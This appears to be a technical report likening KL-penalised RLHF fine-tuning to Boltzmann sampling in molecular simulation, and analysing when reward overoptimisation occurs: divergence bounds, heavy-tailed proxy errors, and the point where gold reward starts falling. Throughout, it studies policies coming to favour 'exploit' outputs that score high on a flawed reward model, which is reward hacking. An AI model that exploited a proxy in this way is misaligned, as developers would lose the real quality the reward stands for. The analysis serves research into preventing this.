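# Policy-gradient fine-tuning and equilibrium Boltzmann sampling: which predictions about reward overoptimisation carry over

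## What is being compared when fine-tuning is likened to a molecular simulation?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes answers to prompts, a second model scores them, and an optimiser changes the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Molecular dynamics simulates how molecules behave by calculating the force on every atom, moving each atom a tiny distance, and repeating this millions of times. The distribution of answers that maximises the usual fine-tuning objective has the same mathematical form as the Boltzmann distribution, which is the distribution of molecular shapes at a fixed temperature.

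Both also rely on an imperfect substitute for something too slow or expensive to consult at every step. Developers fit a reward model to human judgements of which answer is better. Chemists fit a learned potential, a machine-learned function that gives the energy and forces of a molecular configuration, to quantum-chemical calculations. Fine-tuning and simulation then concentrate on the answers or configurations that the substitute favours, including those it favours by mistake. In fine-tuning, the resulting damage is called overoptimisation, the stage at which the score used in training still rises while a more trusted score stalls or falls.

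If a trained model followed the Boltzmann formula, a theorist could predict much about overoptimisation from the reward and the temperature alone. But training is a finite run of small updates, and it may not reach the distribution the formula gives. How far these predictions apply to a trained model depends first on which parts of a simulation correspond to which parts of training, and how closely.

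### Reward, policy and penalty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) starts from this definition, which suits this report because the rest of it concerns the probabilities of whole outputs. The model is a policy, π, and π(y) is the probability that it answers a given prompt with the output y. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before reinforcement learning.

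The reward usually comes from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out the standard statistical model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)]))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of three gives it a 95% chance. Developers train a network r so that the choices people made are likely under this formula, and its score is the proxy reward. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no comparison, so the proxy has no natural zero. Zhao also stresses that the score is an extrapolation for outputs the comparisons did not cover, and that a policy drifts towards those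 outputs during training. The gold reward, g, is the more trusted score that the proxy stands in for; researchers use it to judge outputs but not for training.

In mathematics or programming, a checker that marks answers right or wrong often replaces the reward model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that this changes only the source of r, so the formulas below stay the same.

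Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why fine-tuning should not simply maximise r, and most later work builds on their explanation. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring sequence, or on the few that tie for first place. This collapse would happen even if r captured human preferences perfectly, and a model that only ever wrote the one best sentence would be useless as a language model.

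The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The KL divergence measures that distance as an average log ratio of probabilities, taken under the first of the two distributions:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

It is zero when the two agree everywhere. A policy that kept half of the reference policy's outputs (half by probability), dropped the rest and rescaled would sit log 2, or 0.69 nats, away. The objective is then

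J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with the expectation over outputs drawn from π. The penalty coefficient β is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of reward.

### What one update does

Nobody can list every possible output and solve for the best π directly, so developers use samples to approach it gradually. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a method that works in rounds, for simulated robots and Atari games. Developers later adopted it for RLHF.

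At the start of each round, a frozen copy of the current policy, π_old, writes outputs for a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each output. In the standard practice that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes, the program then subtracts the penalty from each token's reward. The penalty for a token is β times the log ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy. Summed over an output and averaged over many samples, these penalties come to β times the KL divergence.

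Next the program turns rewards into advantages. An advantage A measures how much better a choice turned out than expected. PPO gets this expectation from a value function, typically a second network about the size of the policy, trained to predict future reward from the text so far.

Then comes the update itself. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the policy being adjusted, divided by its probability under π_old. The optimiser raises the average of

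min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip holds ρ within the stated range and ε is a small number, 0.2 in the original paper. If a token had a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective until ρ reaches 1.2 and not beyond. If the advantage was negative, the gain from lowering the probability stops at 0.8. The optimiser makes several passes over the batch in this way, throws the samples away, and a new round starts from the updated policy.

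The clip matters a good deal in practice. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clip nor penalty. It does a different job from the KL penalty above, however, and the two are easy to run together. Clipping restrains each round relative to the round before. It sets no limit on the total distance: ten rounds that each raise a token's probability by a fifth multiply it by more than six. Only β refers back to the starting model. (The 2017 paper also tests a KL penalty of its own and also writes its coefficient as β, but that one measures distance from π_old.)

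*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value function. For each question, GRPO samples a group of outputs from the old policy. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Group size matters because each output is scored relative to its group, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO for that reason. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 per question. GRPO also adds its penalty, an estimate of the KL divergence, directly to the loss, whereas PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward.

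Versions differ in further details. *DeepSeekMath* computes probability ratios token by token, whereas *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes the objective with ratios for whole outputs. In the *DeepSeekMath* run, the optimiser took a single step per batch of samples, so ρ was still 1 at that step and the clip had no effect. None of these details appear in J(π), so two developers can write down the same objective and run rather different procedures.

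### The distribution at the top of the objective

The objective itself has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The subscript λ stands for 1/β, the strength with which the reward reweights the reference policy. This is the tilted distribution. Now take any policy q and measure its divergence from π_λ. Since log π_λ(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z,

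KL(q ‖ π_λ) = KL(q ‖ π_ref) − E[r(y)]/β + log Z

where the expectation is over q. The first two terms on the right are −J(q)/β, so

J(q) = β [ log Z − KL(q ‖ π_λ) ]

Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so J has exactly one maximiser, π_λ, and its maximum value is β log Z. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the identity in this form for any reward with an upper bound and any reference policy that gives every output nonzero probability. Korbak and colleagues derive the same optimum by treating the reference policy as a prior belief and the exponentiated reward as evidence.

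One of Dymetman's toy examples has five possible outputs, with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25 under the reference policy. The first three have a reward of 1 and the others 0. At β = 0.5, the exponential multiplies the weight of each rewarded output by e², about 7.4. After rescaling, the tilted distribution is roughly 0.18, 0.39, 0.32, 0.06 and 0.06. Its expected reward is 0.88, it lies 0.33 nats from the reference policy, and its J is 0.72, compared with 0.50 for the reference policy. A policy that always gives the second output gets full reward, but its J is only 0.24 because it is penalised for lying 1.5 nats from the reference policy.

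The identity also applies to policies that cannot match π_λ. Within any restricted family, the policy with the highest J is the one with the smallest KL(q ‖ π_λ). Korbak and colleagues warn that real networks may well be such a family, since a given architecture may be unable to represent the optimum. On this reading, fine-tuning is an attempt to match a target distribution, and Korbak's thesis treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching for this reason.

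The identity does not describe how training reaches the optimum. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, state that the form of the optimum comes from the objective and does not depend on PPO, GRPO or any other algorithm. The formula is therefore very general, but it describes a trained model only if training found the optimum, an assumption that is easy to make without stating it. In the proof of their first theorem, on how an instruction-tuned model moves from one state to another, Tan and Hong substitute the closed-form optimum for the trained model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* acknowledges that PPO-style and GRPO-style updates optimise surrogates that only approximate the objective, then sets the difference aside. This is a fair way to study the objective, but a much weaker basis for claims about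 a particular model at the end of a particular run.

### The same formula in physics

In molecular dynamics the basic object is a configuration x, the positions of all the atoms. Each configuration has a potential energy U(x), and the force on the atoms is the downhill slope of that energy, −∇U. The program computes the forces, moves every atom a small step, and computes them again at the new positions. Wang, Takaba and colleagues (2024), in *On the design space between molecular mechanics and machine learning force fields*, state the aim of the exercise, which is to generate samples from the equilibrium distribution at temperature T, where each configuration has weight

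exp(−U(x)/kT)

with k the Boltzmann constant. Low-energy shapes are common and high-energy shapes rare, and the temperature decides how sharply. At room temperature kT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole, so a shape that lies 1 kilocalorie per mole lower than another is about five times as likely. Quantum chemistry can supply good values of U but is usually far too slow to run at every step, and this is why chemists simulate with a fitted substitute.

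To put the tilted distribution in the same form, move the reference policy into the exponent:

π_λ(y) = exp(−E(y)/β) / Z, with E(y) = −r(y) − β log π_ref(y)

This is a Boltzmann distribution at temperature β. An output has low energy if it scores well or if the reference policy already made it likely. With this E, J(π) equals minus the average energy plus β times the entropy of π. Maximising J therefore minimises the free energy, which is the average energy minus temperature times entropy. A physical system held at a fixed temperature has its lowest free energy at equilibrium.

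| Molecular simulation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Configuration x | Output y |
| Energy from the learned potential | Proxy reward r(y), with the sign reversed |
| Temperature, as kT | Penalty coefficient β |
| Quantum-chemical reference energy | Gold reward g(y) |
| Boltzmann distribution | Tilted distribution π_λ |
| Equal background weight for all configurations | Reference policy π_ref |

Some of these matches are exact. Neither energy nor the proxy reward has a natural zero, because a constant added to every value cancels when we divide by Z. An error in the potential or the reward model also enters the exponent in the same way, divided by the temperature. A potential that underestimates one shape's energy by 1 kilocalorie per mole makes that shape about five times too common at room temperature, and a reward model that overrates an output by δ makes it exp(δ/β) times too common relative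 to an output that it scores correctly.

The last row of the table needs more care because E(y) contains β, so raising β changes the energy landscape as well as the temperature. Tan and Hong avoid this by taking the negative reward alone as the energy and leaving the reference policy as a background weight on outputs. Their version makes the hot limit easier to see. A very hot molecule spreads over all the shapes open to it, while a policy at very large β returns to π_ref, including its biases. In the cold limit the two agree, since both concentrate on whatever scores best under the stand-in.

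### Where the match is loose

The gold reward is less well defined than a quantum-chemical energy. Wang and colleagues note that density functional theory, a widely used quantum-chemical method, is routinely wrong by more than 1 kilocalorie per mole, but the energy it approximates has a definite value. Human preference is less definite. In two well-known RLHF datasets that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. Learned potentials also fit their reference calculations far more closely than reward models fit human preferences. On one standard benchmark of small molecules, nearly all the competitive potentials have errors well below 0.1 kilocalories per mole, though Wang and colleagues add that simulations run with such potentials can still drift into unphysical shapes.

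A larger difference is that a simulation updates a single configuration (and the atoms' velocities), whereas training updates a probability distribution. The simulation doesn't store the Boltzmann distribution, which has to be estimated by counting configurations over a long run. A policy can produce an independent sample from its current distribution at any time. The two procedures can therefore fail in different ways. A simulation with the right energies may not have run long enough to sample the whole distribution, while a policy samples exactly from its current distribution, which may not be the intended one.

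The energy function stays put during a simulation, whereas the training signal moves with the policy. Korbak and colleagues show that the penalised objective is the same as expected reward under a modified score,

r′(y) = r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

and this score contains π. As an output becomes more likely, its own modified score falls. In GRPO the advantage of an answer depends on the rest of its group as well, so an answer that stood out early in training may be merely average later, with the same words and the same reward. Some procedures go further and change the target. An iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* periodically retrains the reward model on fresh outputs and makes the current policy the new reference, after which the old tilted distribution is no longer the optimum of anything.

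The temperature is also chosen differently. A chemist who wants to know how a protein behaves in the body simulates it at body temperature, whereas β, which acts as the temperature in fine-tuning, is a tuning parameter with no physical value to match. It is commonly set low. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, with rewards rescaled to unit standard deviation within each group. Taken at face value, this means that if one output's reward were one standard deviation above another's, the ratio of their probabilities would be e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times the ratio under the reference policy. A run of ordinary length may not get anywhere near such a distribution.

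The rescaling in GRPO makes the temperature even less well defined. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation while leaving the penalty alone is equivalent to multiplying β by that standard deviation. If a checker marks answers 1 or 0 and β is 0.04, the effective β is 0.02 on a question that the policy gets right half the time, and about 0.005 on one that it gets right one time in 64. The temperature therefore differs between questions and changes as the policy improves. Some developers have dropped the penalty, as Dymetman notes. With β at zero, the objective no longer depends on the reference policy, and under right-or-wrong marking all policies that are always right score equally, even if they produce only a narrow range of answers.

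Finally, a small step means something different in each case. In a simulation, successive configurations are nearly identical, and a molecule must pass through intermediate shapes to get from one shape to another. In fine-tuning, the small steps are changes to the network's parameters. Two outputs sampled in a row from the same policy can have nothing in common, such as a correct proof and a confident but muddled argument, and the policy doesn't have to produce intermediate texts to get from one to the other. A small change to the parameters also shifts the probabilities of a huge number of outputs at once, including many that the policy has never sampled. How those shifts add up depends on the update rule.

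Korbak and colleagues distinguish two broad ways to approximate a target distribution. Sampling methods, such as molecular dynamics, draw from the target, or from something close to it, without writing it down. Variational methods, such as penalised fine-tuning, adjust the parameters of a simpler distribution to bring it as close to the target as possible. Either approach can go wrong because the target doesn't match what people want or because the approximation is poor. A Boltzmann analysis of fine-tuning deals only with the first fault, since the formula for π_λ contains neither a learning rate nor a stopping time.

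## What does equilibrium reasoning predict about overoptimisation?

If training reached the tilted distribution, a theorist who knew the reference policy, both rewards and β could calculate how the gold reward changes as optimisation pressure increases, without simulating training. Six predictions follow from this calculation. Their assumptions differ, and the divergence bound holds even for policies far from equilibrium.

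### A model with three outputs

A small example helps with all six. A prompt has three possible outputs: an ordinary answer, a good answer, and an exploit, which is a bad answer with the highest proxy reward.

| Output | Reference probability | Proxy r | Gold g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 2 | −1 |

The proxy is exactly right about 99.9% of the reference policy's outputs. These numbers are invented, and the results below are calculated from them, not measured. The tilted distribution gives the three outputs weights of 0.9, 0.099e^λ and 0.001e^(2λ). Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities.

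| λ | β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy | Mean gold | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.534 | 0.434 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 2.84 | 0.35 | 0.312 | 0.587 | 0.101 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.097 | 0.582 | 0.321 | 1.22 | 0.26 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.024 | 0.391 | 0.586 | 1.56 | −0.19 | 4.18 |

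The proxy reward rises throughout the table, but the gold reward peaks near λ = 2.84 and ends well below its starting value.

### The divergence bound

Let δ(y) = r(y) − g(y) be the proxy's error on output y. The change in mean gold reward is the change in mean proxy reward minus the change in mean error, so a limit on the change in mean error also limits how far mean gold reward can fall as mean proxy reward rises.

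The penalised objective J can never exceed β log Z, and the proof of that did not depend on r being a reward. Setting β to 1 therefore gives, for any function h of the output and any policy π:

E_π[h] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(h)]

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Now take h = t(δ − E_ref[δ]) for some positive number t, and assume that the error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ under the reference policy. That means log E_ref[exp(t(δ − E_ref[δ]))] ≤ t²σ²/2 for every t, as it would be for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Dividing through by t gives

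E_π[δ] − E_ref[δ] ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2KL). The same argument with −δ limits movement in the other direction. If σ = 1 and the policy has moved 8 nats, the mean error has shifted by at most 4. A developer who saw the proxy rise by 6 over those 8 nats would know that the gold reward had risen by at least 2. If the proxy had risen by only 3, the gold reward could have fallen by 1.

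*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the inequality for the reward, and the same argument works unchanged for the error. The paper also covers errors with somewhat fatter tails, called sub-gamma, where the limit gains an extra term c·KL and so eventually grows in proportion to the divergence. Neither proof assumes that π is a tilted distribution, so both also apply to a half-trained or badly tuned policy.

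The limit is hard to apply because a sample of ordinary outputs does not reveal σ. In the three-output model, the error is 3 on the exploit and 0 elsewhere, so its standard deviation under the reference policy is 0.09. The smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is 0.81, more than eight times as large, because the condition must also account for policies that produce the exploit much more often. At λ = 5, the actual shift is 1.75. This σ gives a limit of 2.33, but using the standard deviation instead would give 0.27, which is too low.

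The tilted distribution π_λ has the highest mean proxy reward of any policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is no larger than its own. The KL penalty for any such policy q is no larger than that for π_λ, so q cannot have a higher mean proxy reward, since J(q) ≤ J(π_λ). Dymetman gives the geometric version of this result for bounded rewards. The result does not extend to gold reward, and a policy with the same divergence but less proxy reward may have more gold reward or less.

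### When a small divergence guarantees little

The bound fails if large errors are not rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result for proxy rewards that are heavy-tailed under the reference policy and have a finite mean. For any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

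The policy constructed in their proof raises the total probability of outputs that score above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and keeps the relative probabilities of outputs on the same side of the threshold unchanged. The outputs above the threshold score at least t, so they contribute at least c to the mean. The divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the reference probability of scoring above t. Under a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises. Under an exponential tail the divergence levels off, and under a normal tail it grows.

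Suppose, for instance, that the probability of scoring above x is x⁻³ for every x above 1. Giving a total probability of 0.001 to outputs that score above 10,000 raises the mean by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the original distribution. Giving a total probability of 0.00001 to outputs that score above a million raises the mean by about the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats.

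If the reward has a heavy upper tail, there is also no equilibrium. The sum Z contains exp(λr), so the tail makes Z infinite for every positive λ. The tilted distribution therefore doesn't exist, and J has no maximum at any β.

The gold reward need not collapse. If it is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference policy has nearly the same mean gold reward as the reference policy, however high its proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this failure to improve catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. For the policy to do harm at a tiny divergence, the gold reward must have a heavy lower tail, as it might if a few outputs were disastrous. Applying the same construction to −g then gives a policy that is close to the reference policy but has a very low mean gold reward. In both cases the theorem shows only that such a policy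 exists, and Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Texts of limited length form a finite set, so no reward on them is strictly heavy-tailed, but a heavy-tailed curve could still fit the range of scores that occurs. Pythia's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Sampling explores extreme scores poorly, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with very high Starling scores. The best sequence they found was so improbable under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would lie 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only 0.026 in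 mean reward.

This is decent evidence that the exception did not apply to those two models, but weaker evidence about errors in general. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and no search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Developers who expect heavy tails could change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence of order above 1, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. Any fixed limit on this divergence prevents unbounded inflation of the reward, provided that the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. The guarantee does not cover power laws such as x⁻³.

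### The turning point

The divergence bound limits the damage without saying whether any occurs. For the tilted distribution an exact formula does. Since log π_λ(y) = log π_ref(y) + λr(y) − log Z, and the derivative of log Z with respect to λ is E_λ[r], the mean under π_λ,

d log π_λ(y)/dλ = r(y) − E_λ[r]

Multiplying by g(y)π_λ(y) and adding up over outputs gives

dE_λ[g]/dλ = Cov_λ(g, r)

The gold reward rises while the covariance between proxy and gold scores under the current distribution is positive, and falls once it turns negative. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) derives the same condition for a method that draws several outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr).

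At λ = 0 the covariance is taken under the reference policy, so optimising a proxy that correlates with gold on ordinary outputs will raise the gold reward at first. The strength of that correlation is a poor guide to what happens at larger λ. In the three-output model the correlation under the reference policy is 0.95, but the gold reward still ends up below zero.

Optimising an imperfect proxy need not make the gold reward fall. Suppose that gold reward g and error δ are independent and normally distributed under the reference policy, each with variance 1. The factor exp(λr) splits into exp(λg) and exp(λδ), so tilting raises both means by λ and leaves the two independent with the same variances. The KL divergence is λ². At KL = 2, λ is √2, and the mean proxy reward has risen by 2.83 and the mean gold reward by 1.41. At every divergence, half of the gain in mean proxy reward is error, but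 the mean gold reward keeps rising as λ increases.

Independence matters more here than normality. If gold and error are independent under the reference policy and Z is finite, the same split keeps them independent under π_λ, so Cov_λ(g, r) equals the variance of g, which cannot be negative. Kwa and colleagues prove a related result: if gold reward and error are independent and light-tailed and the gold reward has no upper limit, then the mean gold reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. They note that independence seems not to hold in practice and suspect that this explains the falls in gold reward that other researchers have reported.

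The gold reward can rise and then fall only if the relationship between proxy and gold differs between ordinary and high scores. Dependence between gold and error is not enough. If they are jointly normal but correlated, the covariance stays the same at every λ, so the gold reward rises or falls linearly with λ. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) draws a similar distinction without tilting, in a model where the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. Normal discrepancies produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law, while a power-law discrepancy with a thicker tail than the goal makes measure and goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

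The gold reward can have more than one turning point as λ increases, contrary to Khalaf and colleagues' further claim that any bounded gold reward has at most one. A counterexample adds to the three-output model a fourth output with a reference probability of one in a million, a proxy reward of 3 and a gold reward of 1. The mean gold reward then climbs to 0.49, falls to −0.23 near λ = 5.8, recovers to 0.50 by λ = 8 and approaches 1 after that. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about sign changes of a fixed function to one that varies with λ. The tilted distribution's gold reward does have at most one peak if the average gold reward among outputs with a given proxy score rises up to some score and falls beyond it. The usual expectation of a single peak therefore depends on an assumption about the proxy, which a proxy with several kinds of error could easily violate.

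Mroueh proposes a different explanation for the decline in gold reward. He shows that the gold reward of the tilted distribution cannot exceed its proxy reward minus a term for how much the proxy overestimates. But this upper limit does not force gold reward to fall. In the three-output model at λ = 5, the limit is 1.4, well above the actual gold reward of −0.19.

In principle, a developer could find the turning point before training. The tilted distribution only reweights the reference policy's outputs, so a sample of those outputs with both scores is enough to estimate the covariance at any λ. Khalaf and colleagues base a tuning procedure on this idea. But the sample can again miss rare outputs. In the three-output model, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no exploit, in which case the estimated gold reward would keep rising with λ and never reach a turning point.

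### Interchangeability of penalty and stopping

Developers can restrain optimisation by charging β per nat of divergence, or by watching the divergence and stopping when it reaches a limit. Under the equilibrium picture the choice makes no difference. Write the divergence of the tilted distribution as λE_λ[r] − log Z and differentiate:

dKL(π_λ ‖ π_ref)/dλ = λ Var_λ(r)

This is positive for every λ above zero unless all outputs have the same reward, so each divergence the family can reach corresponds to exactly one λ. The tilted distribution also has the highest proxy reward at its KL, so it maximises the proxy subject to a cap on divergence. Mroueh writes the two solutions side by side, and they have the same formula. Gold reward at equilibrium therefore depends only on KL, however the developer set the KL.

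Dymetman works out the correspondence for right-or-wrong rewards, where it has a simple form. If the reference policy is right with probability A, then reaching a success rate of μ requires

λ = log[μ/(1 − μ)] + log[(1 − A)/A]

Reaching 90% accuracy requires λ = 4.4 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and λ = 2.2 if it is right half the time. The same β can therefore mean very different amounts of optimisation. With many prompts, the equivalence also requires the cap to apply to the divergence averaged over prompts. Capping each prompt's divergence separately would give each prompt its own λ, which no single β can match.

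A cap is not quite the same as stopping early, which gives a tilted distribution only if the run passes through tilted distributions. An idealised run would do so if each step multiplied the probability of every output by exp(ηr), for a small η, and rescaled. After k steps the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(kηr(y)), which is the tilted distribution with λ = kη. In the three-output model, stopping such a run when λ reaches 2.84 gives the same policy as a penalised run at β = 0.35. An update rule that departs from the tilted distributions can reach the same KL with a different mixture of outputs, and so with a different gold reward.

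### Preserved proportions

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z:

π_λ(a)/π_λ(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp(λ[r(a) − r(b)])

If a and b have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so their odds are the same as under the reference policy at every λ. Suppose a checker gives two correct proofs a reward of 1 each, and the reference policy writes the shorter one three times as often as the longer one. The shorter proof is still three times as likely under the tilted distribution, however small β becomes.

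When answers are marked only right or wrong, the equilibrium policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model as β goes to zero. This is the reference policy with wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In his five-output example, the three correct outputs end with probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, each twice its reference value. He shows that the filtered model is the closest to the reference policy of all policies that are always right. Equilibrium reasoning therefore predicts that optimising for correctness removes wrong answers and keeps the variety among right ones.

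The assumption of exactly equal rewards suits a checker, but it can easily fail for a learned reward model, which might score two answers 0.1 apart even if a person would call them equally good. At β = 0.04, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e^2.5, or about 12. A low β therefore turns noise in the reward model into strong preferences, and the resulting loss of variety would be consistent with equilibrium.

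### Use of rare errors

The same ratio shows when a rare exploit overtakes a common good answer. Setting the ratio to 1 and taking logarithms gives

λ[r(exploit) − r(good)] = log[π_ref(good)/π_ref(exploit)]

In the three-output model, the exploit's reward is 1 higher than the good answer's, but the good answer starts out 99 times as common. The two become equally likely at λ = ln 99, or about 4.6, where their gold rewards cancel and the mean gold reward is exactly zero. The mean gold reward starts falling earlier, at λ = 2.84, when the exploit's probability is still 10%. Waiting for exploits to become the most common output would therefore catch the problem late.

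Rarity offers little protection because the reward advantage an exploit needs grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, it would overtake the good answer at λ = 11.5 instead of 4.6. At β = 0.04, a behaviour that the reference policy shows once in a million outputs needs a reward advantage of only 0.55 to become as likely as one that it shows nearly always. At one in a trillion, it needs 1.1. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) states the same threshold condition and concludes that behaviour can seem to change suddenly when the reward gap or β crosses the threshold. In the three-output model the change is fairly gradual, with the odds of exploit to good going from one in ten to ten to one as β falls from 0.43 to 0.14.

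Some outputs are very improbable even on a log scale. The sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by search had a log probability of about −1,340 and scored 2.57 above Llama's average, so λ would have to be more than 500 for the sequence just to match the combined probability of ordinary outputs with average scores.

The prediction assumes that the reference policy gives the exploit some probability, since reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero, but the exploit need not ever have been sampled. The tilted distribution reweights every possible output, including those too rare to appear in a billion samples. An optimiser that learns from samples, however, must sample an exploit, or something related to it, before the reward can make the exploit more likely.

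### Independence from history

J has a single maximiser, which depends only on the reference policy, the proxy reward and β. Every procedure that reaches the maximum therefore ends at the same distribution, whatever its learning rate, batch size, random seed or prompt order. Two developers who use the same reference policy, proxy reward and β should get the same gold reward. Korbak and colleagues count it as a strength of the Bayesian view that the choice of target does not depend on the method used to approximate it.

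A stronger consequence is that overoptimisation should be reversible. In the three-output model at β = 0.2, 59% of outputs are exploits. If β is then raised to 0.5 and training continues until the policy settles again, equilibrium reasoning predicts the λ = 2 row of the table, with 3% exploits and a gold reward of 0.40, just as if the policy had never been trained at β = 0.2.

These predictions hold only if the reference policy and the reward stay fixed. If a developer makes the current policy the new reference after each round, as in the iterative version of GRPO, the exponentials multiply, so K rounds at strength λ are equivalent to one round at Kλ. Three rounds at β = 0.5 in the three-output model would give gold rewards of 0.40, 0.26 and −0.60, although each round uses the same mild penalty. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) derives this accumulation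 for image-generating diffusion models and warns that it can amplify the exploitation of an imperfect reward model. Moving the reference gradually towards the policy, by averaging their parameters, slows the accumulation, but repeated updates still tend to accumulate reward tilt unless there is also a penalty tied to the original reference.

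## How does molecular dynamics approach equilibrium, and when does it fail?

Apart from the divergence bound, the equilibrium predictions concern a distribution that training may never reach. Molecular simulations can also fail to reach equilibrium, but their failure is easier to analyse because the equation of motion is simple and has a known equilibrium.

### Force, friction and random kicks

An isolated molecule keeps its total energy, but a molecule in water constantly trades energy with its surroundings. Langevin dynamics imitates that trade without simulating the surroundings. For an atom of mass m at position x with velocity v,

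m dv/dt = −∇U(x) − mγv + √(2mγkT) ξ(t)

The first term on the right is the force from the potential, which pushes the atom downhill in energy. The second is friction, which slows the atom at a rate γ. The third is random kicks from the noise ξ(t), which averages to zero and is uncorrelated from one moment to the next.

Friction removes energy and the kicks add it, and the fluctuation–dissipation relation relates their sizes. Over a short time dt, friction reduces the variance V of the velocity in one direction by 2γV dt, and the kicks increase it by 2γ(kT/m) dt. These changes cancel when V = kT/m, which is the correct value at temperature T.

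The Boltzmann distribution over positions and velocities gives each state the weight exp(−H/kT), where H is the potential energy U plus the kinetic energy. Motion under the force alone conserves H. A set of starting states can change shape as it moves, but it always fills the same total volume of positions and velocities. The force therefore leaves the Boltzmann distribution unchanged. Friction and random kicks act only on velocities, and they preserve the velocities' Boltzmann distribution, which is normal with variance kT/m. So a system that starts in the Boltzmann distribution stays in it, and its positions alone have weight exp(−U/kT).

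When friction is strong, the same balance appears in the positions alone. Probability p flows downhill in proportion to −p∇U and spreads from regions where p is high in proportion to −kT∇p. If p is proportional to exp(−U/kT), then kT∇p equals −p∇U and the two flows cancel at every point. This is called detailed balance, and it means that at equilibrium the molecule goes from shape A to shape B as often as from B to A.

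Some popular ways of controlling temperature give a simulation the wrong equilibrium, however long it runs. The Berendsen thermostat does this by damping the natural fluctuations in kinetic energy, as *Non-Maxwellian Velocity Statistics in Supercooled Liquids* (2026) explains.

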